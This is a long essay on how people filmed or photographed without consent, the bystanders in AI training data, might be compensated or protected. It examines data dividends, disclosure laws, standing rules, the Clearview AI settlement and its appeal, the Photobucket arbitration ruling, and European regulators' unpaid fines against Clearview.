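Imagine two neighbours who each value keeping their habits private at $10. Full information about either one is worth $7 to a company. If their habits had nothing in common, the company would offer at most $7, both would refuse, and that would be the right result. Now suppose data about one neighbour reveal 80% of the information about the other. The company pays the first neighbour $10 and gets information worth $7 about him and $5.60 about the second, a profit of $2.60. The second neighbour loses privacy worth $8 and gets nothing. If the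 company later wants the rest of her information, it can buy it for $2, because that is all her remaining privacy is worth to her.

In *The Economics of Social Data* (2022), Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan reach a similar conclusion about firms that buy and resell data. The more people whose data predict each other's behaviour, the less the firm has to pay each of them, and with very many people it can keep nearly all the value.

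The second neighbour is a bystander to somebody else's sale, much like the person whose friend turns on a meeting recorder. The comparison with street pictures is looser, because other pedestrians' pictures do not reduce the woman's privacy. The effect on the price is still similar, since the company could use any other pedestrian's picture if she held out for a dollar. A market would therefore pay her almost nothing even if she legally owned her image, and a higher price would have to come from collective bargaining or legislation.

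### A cheque or a public fund

A public fund avoids the problem of identifying bystanders. Alaska has paid an annual dividend from its oil wealth since 1982, and residents qualify by living in the state, without having to show any connection to the oil. A city could similarly charge camera fleets a fee and spend the money on safer crossings, which would benefit the woman and the newspaper seller with almost no distribution costs. Vincent and colleagues note that pooling the money also makes it unnecessary to value each example. In their simulations, some of the valuation methods caused the large inequality in payments.

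Vincent and colleagues point out that a dividend can also pay for data that companies collected years ago, whereas ordinary data markets reward only new contributions. This helps bystanders, who cannot sell pictures that have already been used to train a model.

The disadvantage of the fund is that someone the cameras film every day gets the same as someone who never leaves a village the cameras do not visit. The newspaper seller might fairly say that a new crossing on the other side of the city does not compensate him for ten years of pictures of his stall. Governments can also spend such money on other things, so the law would have to specify what the fee is for.

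How the fund raises its money may matter more to bystanders than how it spends it. A tax on an AI company's revenue gives the company no reason to film fewer people. Vincent and colleagues mention charging instead for each unit of data, with a higher price for more sensitive data. If a company had to pay for every frame showing a recognisable person, but not for frames in which whole figures were blurred, it would blur more and keep less. The woman would gain more from that than from her 20 cents. The charge could exempt pedestrian detectors, which need unblurred figures.

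On balance, a fund suits large street models, while individual payment suits small collections where the company can find the speakers or subjects and each person's data made a noticeable difference to the model.

### Does paying imply permission?

The law sometimes lets payment replace permission. In the United States, anybody can record their own version of a song that has already been released if they pay the songwriter a set fee, and the songwriter can't refuse. Lawyers call this a liability rule, under which you may take something as long as you pay for it. Under a property rule, you need the owner's agreement. A data dividend with no right to refuse is a liability rule. If the dividend were 20 cents per person, a company could train on any bystander's data for that amount, whether or not the person agreed.

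People also tend to treat a charge as a price. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) found that when Israeli day-care centres began fining parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, and they kept doing so after the centres dropped the fine. A company that pays into a data fund might similarly think it owed the public nothing more, and judges or regulators might agree when they weigh its interests against those of the people in its training images.

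Money is the wrong remedy for somebody who objects to helping build an image generator, because an unrequested 20 cents does not address her complaint that nobody asked her. Payments are most dangerous if a company makes them conditional on giving up other rights, because people with little money would be the most likely to accept.

Payment does not have to replace people's rights. Employers who compensate workers for injuries still have to keep the workplace safe. A law that set up a data fund could state that a payment gives the company no permission to record and does not affect people's rights to notice, objection and deletion. The newspaper seller could then benefit from the fund and still ask a company to leave recordings of his corner out of the training data for its next model.

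## Proof, standing and collective lawsuits

The newspaper seller may have to sue if a company refuses to leave recordings of his corner out of the training data for its next model. He would need to find out that the company recorded him, show that it trained on the recording, and persuade a court that this injured him. Someone would also have to pay his lawyers, and a court or regulator would have to be able to act against the company.

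Companies sometimes tell their customers about a new use of their data, but bystanders usually hear of it from someone else, if at all. Clearview AI had been collecting faces from public websites before *The New York Times* exposed its business in January 2020. The photo-storage company Photobucket emailed its users about plans to license their pictures for AI training, but had no way to email people who appeared in those pictures without having an account.

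### What disclosure laws reveal

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover the datasets' sources or owners, roughly how many data points they contain, when the developer collected them, whether it bought or licensed any, and whether they include personal information.

The EU's AI Act requires a similar summary from developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission published a template in July 2025. Developers give the size of their data in broad ranges, name the largest public datasets, and list the web domains from which they took the most content, normally the top 10%. They describe data from their services' users and from other sources only in general terms.

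Neither law lets people look up their own pictures. From a summary of an image generator's training data, the woman on the crossing might learn that the developer used more than a billion images, some of them taken by its own cars between March 2025 and June 2026. She could not tell whether the cars had passed her or whether the developer had kept the frame. Pictures from smart glasses would probably appear as user data, although many of the people in them are not users. The summary might not list a friend's blog with a holiday picture on it, because the domain is too small. Neither law requires a summary for a pedestrian detector, because it is neither generative nor general-purpose.

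The summaries can at least help a bystander rule out some models. If the developer stopped collecting data in June, footage of her crossing the road in July is not in that version. A summary that names a camera fleet and a period may also help her start a lawsuit, since she can compare it with the company's published survey dates. A searchable index of everybody in the training set would help her much more, but it would be a face-search engine much like Clearview's.

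### Showing that you were in the training set

In American lawsuits, each side can demand relevant files from the other, a process called discovery. Judges normally allow it only after the plaintiff has made a plausible allegation, so a bystander has to make one before she can see the list of training files that would prove her case.

Meta is relying on this difficulty in a proposed class action in Illinois federal court, where Facebook and Instagram users allege that it used their facial data to train AI. According to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*, Meta has asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the plaintiffs cannot show that it used their specific photos. It also argues that it is exempt from BIPA, the Illinois law on face scans, because it has a financial services subsidiary. A bystander would know less than these plaintiffs, who have accounts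 and so at least know which pictures they gave Meta.

Two other cases show that a claim can depend on who holds the data. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, upheld the dismissal of a suit by owners of Samsung phones and tablets because they had not plausibly alleged that Samsung had their biometric data (Law360, *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*). In September Apple failed to end a suit over the faceprints in its Photos app. The judge held that face data count as Apple's under BIPA even when stored encrypted in its cloud (Rijo, 2026, *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos*).

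Courts need some filter, or anyone could make a company disclose its records on a guess. But a plaintiff who has to identify the exact photo needs information that only the company has, and membership tests are too weak on large models to replace it. A fairer test would be whether the plaintiff belongs to a group whose data the company admits using. Adults with public Instagram posts could meet that test, because Meta says it trains on such posts. The newspaper seller could meet it with a snapshot of the camera car at his corner, but the woman could meet it only if she had noticed the car.

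Clearview's opponents had less trouble because its product is designed to find every picture of a person. The company says it has collected more than 60 billion images, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025).

### An injury that a court recognises

Federal courts in the United States hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury, a requirement called standing. Breaking a statute does not always cause such an injury. Zellmer, the man who never joined Facebook, could not sue over its missing deletion schedule because it had not caused him a concrete injury.

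State courts have their own rules on standing. Illinois's Supreme Court held in 2019 that people can sue under BIPA without showing any harm beyond the violation itself, so plaintiffs there may prefer to stay out of federal court. In one early suit, Clearview moved the case from state to federal court. The plaintiff argued that she lacked standing there, and Clearview argued that she had it. The Seventh Circuit ruled for her in January 2021 and the case returned to state court, the trade site Biometric Update reported. Judge David Hamilton agreed with the result but wrote that the precedents did not offer a predictable rule.

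This helps bystanders, who can seldom show that a recording cost them anything, but only in a state with a law like BIPA.

In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. The person must have suffered damage, which can be distress and need not be serious. The woman on the crossing would have to show that finding out upset her, and might then receive a small sum.

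Britain has been stricter about collective claims. In 2021 its Supreme Court blocked a claim against Google on behalf of more than four million iPhone users, because nobody had shown what damage each user had suffered. In October 2026 the court took up whether modest distress over a data breach can justify compensation. Lawyers think the case could make mass claims possible again, according to Law360's *Justices To Test Damages Threshold In Data Privacy Claims*.

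### Who pays for the case

Few bystanders could afford to sue alone over a loss this small. In a class action, a few named plaintiffs sue for everyone with a similar claim, and the lawyers usually take their fee from what the class wins. BIPA makes such cases attractive by setting damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, plus legal fees.

A 2024 amendment to BIPA has reduced the possible damages, however. Courts could previously count every scan separately, but now a person can recover only once, no matter how many times a company scanned their face. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains that this limit also applies to older cases in the Seventh Circuit's federal courts.

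Collecting a large award also requires a defendant that can pay it. If all 12.8 million people in Illinois each won $1,000 from Clearview, the company would owe $12.8 billion, about 57 times its value in January 2024.

### The claims against Clearview

Clearview copies photographs from public websites and computes a string of numbers from each face. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back other pictures of that person, with links to the source pages. Many of the people in its database appear in photographs that someone else took. Their lawsuit is about the database rather than training, but they are in much the same position as bystanders in a training set, since they had no dealings with the company.

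After the newspaper article, people sued in Illinois and New York, and a judicial panel brought eleven cases together in Chicago. The combined complaint named the company, its founders and the department store Macy's, a former customer. The claims differed by state:

| Group | Main claims |
|---|---|
| Everyone in the United States whose biometric data were in the database | Unjust enrichment, and a declaration of the parties' rights |
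| Illinois residents | BIPA |
| California residents | Unfair competition, use of identity, right of publicity, and privacy under the state constitution |
| New York residents | The state's publicity statute |
| Virginia residents | Use of identity, and the state's computer crimes act |

Only BIPA was written for biometric data, so the Illinois claim was the strongest. The nationwide group had the weakest claim, unjust enrichment, and the rules for it differ from state to state.

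### A stake instead of cash

The first settlement talks failed in 2022 because the plaintiffs wanted a large cash payment that Clearview could not make. In 2023 the two sides agreed on a payment equal to the value of 23% of the company. The plaintiffs' lawyers valued Clearview at about $225 million in January 2024, so the stake was worth about $51.75 million.

The class would be paid if Clearview sold shares to the public, merged or was sold. A retired judge acting as settlement master could instead sell the class's stake to an outside buyer or, before the end of September 2027, demand cash equal to 17% of Clearview's revenue since the trial judge approved the deal. Clearview did not agree to any new limits on its business.

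The settlement gave each person ten shares in Illinois, five in California, New York or Virginia, and one anywhere else. The table shows the result if everyone in the United States had a face in the database and filed a claim. It uses the 2020 census and leaves out lawyers' fees.

| | People | Shares each | Payment each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 12.8 million | 10 | 72 cents |
| California, New York and Virginia | 68.4 million | 5 | 36 cents |
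| Everywhere else | 250.3 million | 1 | 7 cents |

These groups hold about 720 million shares between them, so $51.75 million comes to just over 7 cents a share. Most people ignore settlement notices, and those who claimed would get more only because most of the people in the database got nothing. If one person in a hundred claimed, at the same rate in every state, someone in Illinois would get about $72 and someone in Ohio about $7.

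None of the eight original class representatives accepted the deal. The lead lawyers suggested that some wanted only a change in Clearview's conduct, while others wanted to bankrupt it or go after its customers. The lawyers replaced them with four new representatives, who agreed. Biometric Update reports that the attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia opposed the settlement because it did not guarantee any money. The trial judge still approved it on 20 March 2025.

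### The objections that failed

Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, who belonged only to the nationwide group, appealed. Their lawyers, from the consumer group Public Citizen, argued that the deal gave people little in return for giving up their claims and in effect made them endorse what they were suing over. The Seventh Circuit rejected most of their arguments but cancelled the approval on 13 July 2026, in an opinion by Judge Hamilton (2026), *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*.

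The objectors complained that the settlement let Clearview carry on as before. Hamilton replied that a court could not base a nationwide order on BIPA, an Illinois statute. A separate settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union had already barred Clearview from giving private parties access to the database, except where BIPA allows it. Hamilton called the nationwide unjust enrichment claim speculative because Clearview took pictures that were already public, and the objectors could not name a biometric class action in which a court had ordered a company to change its conduct for unjust enrichment. Winning such an order would almost certainly have required a trial, which could have used up Clearview's money.

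This part of the decision is discouraging for people in street footage, since most of them live in states without a law like BIPA. A company can argue that what happens in the street is at least as public as a picture on the web.

The objectors also pointed out that the stake might end up worthless. Hamilton accepted this but thought going to trial was worse. The mediator had found that Clearview could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars, so the class might have won at trial and then had to compete with other creditors in bankruptcy. Other companies had settled biometric claims for amounts ranging from Snap's $35 million to Facebook's $650 million, which made $51.75 million look reasonable for a small company. However, the trial judge had not looked at Clearview's revenue herself, so nobody had made a finding about what the cash option was worth. Hamilton wanted that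 corrected if the parties came back with a similar deal.

### Do victims become shareholders?

Under the proposed deal, people who had sued to stop Clearview would get more money the more successfully it searched for faces. Margaret Schaack criticised the deal in the *University of Chicago Law Review* in 2025, writing that such settlements raise a special moral problem because they let a company that caused harm grow more profitable while "transforming victims into shareholders". The objectors adopted her argument.

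Hamilton called such criticisms "thoughtful" but did not think they were reason to reject the settlement. How much they mattered depended on whether Clearview's current business was unlawful, and the objectors had not identified a statute that it clearly violated. He noted that the database had helped solve crimes and clear innocent people, though the trial judge had also worried about excessive surveillance and racial inequity. He left it to legislators to weigh these benefits and risks, since a court reviewing a settlement decides only whether it is fair, reasonable and adequate.

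That seems right about what judges may do, but it does not address the moral complaint. Defenders of such deals usually say that any compensation comes out of the company's earnings, but a one-time cash payment leaves the victims with no stake in what the company does afterwards.

The conflict is tiny for any one person. If Clearview doubled in value, a member of the nationwide group would get 14 cents instead of 7, which is unlikely to make anyone support face recognition. But the settlement master has a legal duty to look after the class's money. Many members might want a new law restricting face searches, and such a law would reduce the value of the stake he has to protect. The class would get no say over the business, since the settlement offered only money.

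Schaack suggested letting class members sell their shares to one another, so that anyone uneasy about profiting from Clearview could take cash early. Hamilton found the idea intriguing. It would suit a settlement with large shares much better than one with 7-cent shares, where running the market would cost more than the payments.

### The objection that succeeded

Giving more to the Illinois group left less for the others, and no one in the negotiations represented only the people with one share. The representatives who approved the deal each lived in one of the four favoured states. They also belonged to the nationwide group, but they stood to gain if it received less.

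Hamilton relied on *Amchem* (1997), a Supreme Court decision about asbestos victims that requires separate representation when groups within a class have seriously conflicting interests. He thought Illinois residents probably deserved more than the others because their claim was stronger, but he objected that a court could not know how much more when the people who got least had not taken part in the bargaining. He also thought replacing all eight original representatives might be a warning sign, and told the trial judge to consider it if the parties reached another settlement.

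The ruling matters for lawsuits that combine customers with bystanders, such as the one over Meta's glasses. The two groups have different claims, and a company may find it cheaper to satisfy its customers, for example with a refund or discount that bystanders cannot use. By Hamilton's reasoning, the bystanders should have their own representative and lawyer before anyone divides the money.

The Clearview case is back with the trial judge, and the parties do not seem to have announced a new settlement. Clearview's lawyer told the appeals court that the company had been setting money aside since the earlier settlement was approved in 2025, and it is unclear what will happen to that money. Vermont is suing Clearview separately. In Canada, where Clearview operated until July 2020, an appeal court has revived a proposed class action, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview takes fresh legal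 hits over Canada class action, UK fine*.

### Can an uploader's terms bind the people in the picture?

The lawsuit against Photobucket concerns AI training more directly. The company had more than 100 million registered users at its peak and holds about 13 billion photographs, many in accounts that nobody has opened for years. The plaintiffs allege that in 2024 its chief executive announced plans to license the archive to companies that train image generators or build face recognition databases. Photobucket then emailed its users new terms and, according to Olshan's *Colorado Federal Court Allows Privacy and AI Training Claims to Proceed*, allegedly treated anyone who did not opt out within 45 days as having agreed. The only option for users who objected was to have their photos deleted.

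Mac Pierce, an artist from Chicago, and three other people sued. Their proposed class includes people who appear in the photos but never had an account and so cannot opt out, according to Courthouse News' *Photobucket users and subjects sue to stop images from being sold*. One plaintiff, Sean Hughes, never had an account but appears in pictures uploaded by another plaintiff, Niki Hughes.

Photobucket wanted a private arbitrator to decide the dispute, as its 2024 terms required. A contract normally binds only the people who made it, with exceptions such as third-party beneficiaries, people whom the contract was designed to benefit. The judge held that Sean Hughes was not a beneficiary of any version of Photobucket's terms and that the arbitration clause did not bind him, according to *Photobucket's Attempted TOS Amendment Mostly Fails* on Eric Goldman's blog. Niki Hughes had to arbitrate because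 the terms she accepted when she joined included a warning that Photobucket could change them.

This ruling is sensible and should help many bystanders. If an uploader's terms could bind everybody in a picture, someone could lose their right to go to court because a friend clicked "agree". The same reasoning suggests that the uploader cannot consent to face scanning for others, since BIPA requires permission from the person scanned or their legally authorised representative. A user who took the photograph can still let the company copy it, because the photographer usually owns the copyright.

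His victory has been of little practical use so far because the judge paused the whole case until Niki Hughes's arbitration ends, although the arbitrator's decision will not bind the other plaintiffs. Bloomberg Law's *Photobucket Can Arbitrate Some Claims in Biometric-Privacy Suit* (2026) confirms the pause, so Olshan's headline that the claims are going ahead is misleading. Photobucket had also asked the court in December 2025 to dismiss the suit, partly for lack of jurisdiction.

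The plaintiffs also do not know who bought the pictures. In one email, Photobucket warned Pierce that it might already have sold his photos for AI training, but it did not name a buyer, and the complaint lists "unknown defendants" alongside the company. If someone has already trained a model on the pictures, Sean Hughes could win against Photobucket without learning whose model it is.

### Fines that nobody collects

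In Europe, a bystander can complain to a regulator for free and leave the investigation to it. Several regulators have investigated Clearview and ruled against the company.

| Regulator | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| France | €20 million, and more in 2023 for not paying | Unpaid |
| Greece | €20 million in 2022 | Unpaid |
| Italy | €20 million in 2022 | Unpaid |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million in 2024, with up to €5.1 million more if the violations continued | Unpaid |
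| Austria | Processing found unlawful, with no fine | Ignored |
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million in 2022 | Under appeal |

*How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon and Italy's IrpiMedia, found in April 2025 that Clearview had not paid any of its fines in EU countries and appeared not to have deleted Europeans' data. The Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU's General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) reports that the Dutch decision also included four orders that in effect require Clearview to stop operating in the EU.

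Clearview argues that the GDPR does not apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU. Regulators think it does apply, but they have no Clearview assets to seize, and the United States has no treaty under which it would collect a European regulator's fine. Greece tried to deliver its decision through its consulate in New York, but no Clearview representative came to collect it, according to a document from September 2024. A Greek official told Solomon that the authority had chosen the maximum fine to name and shame the company and never expected to receive the money.

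Deletion orders have been no more effective. Clearview's former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said the company cannot delete French residents' data because nobody can tell from a public photo whether a person is French. This is partly true, since a face does not show where someone lives. But Clearview stores links to the pages its pictures came from, which often give some indication. It also told Hamburg's regulator that it had deleted certain data.

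Regulators have begun to look for people they can reach. The Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could face large penalties for using Clearview, and investigated whether Clearview's directors are personally liable. In October 2025 the campaign group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. Austrian law makes some data protection violations a crime, so executives could be arrested when they travel to Europe. The threat of arrest may worry managers more than a fine the company can ignore, but it depends on prosecutors taking up the case.

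### The British appeal

Clearview contested the British fine. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator had no power over the company, but in October 2025 the Upper Tribunal mostly sided with the regulator. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the Upper Tribunal found that Clearview's processing is related to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK, which is one of the grounds on which British data protection law applies to foreign companies.

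The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge from 19 to 21 October 2026 and does not seem to have ruled yet. According to Rijo (2026), *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, the judges must decide whether Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour. If it doesn't, they must decide whether its work is related to its clients' monitoring, and whether serving foreign governments puts it outside the law. Rijo's account relies on the written argument of Privacy International, a charity that supports the regulator in the case. The charity argues that only states can claim state immunity, so a private company cannot claim it through the police forces it works for.

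Clearview also argues that an order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt (2026), *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. If Ton-That was right that the company cannot sort faces by country, it might have to delete far more than British faces to be sure of complying.

A win for the regulator would not settle the case, because the Upper Tribunal sent the question of whether Clearview broke the law back to the lower tribunal. The regulator would then still have to collect a British fine from an American company. The ruling might also do little for people in training sets. Clearview's customers look for particular people, whereas a foreign developer that trains a pedestrian detector on British street footage may not be monitoring anyone.

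Most companies that film streets are easier to reach than Clearview. Solomon's experts say that European regulators have been able to enforce the law against Google, Amazon and Meta, which have established businesses in the EU. A company that sends camera cars to Tallinn or London at least has cars there and usually wants to return. A developer abroad that only buys the footage is harder to reach. The newspaper seller could sue the company whose cars filmed him at his corner, but he might have no way to reach the developer that trained on the recordings.
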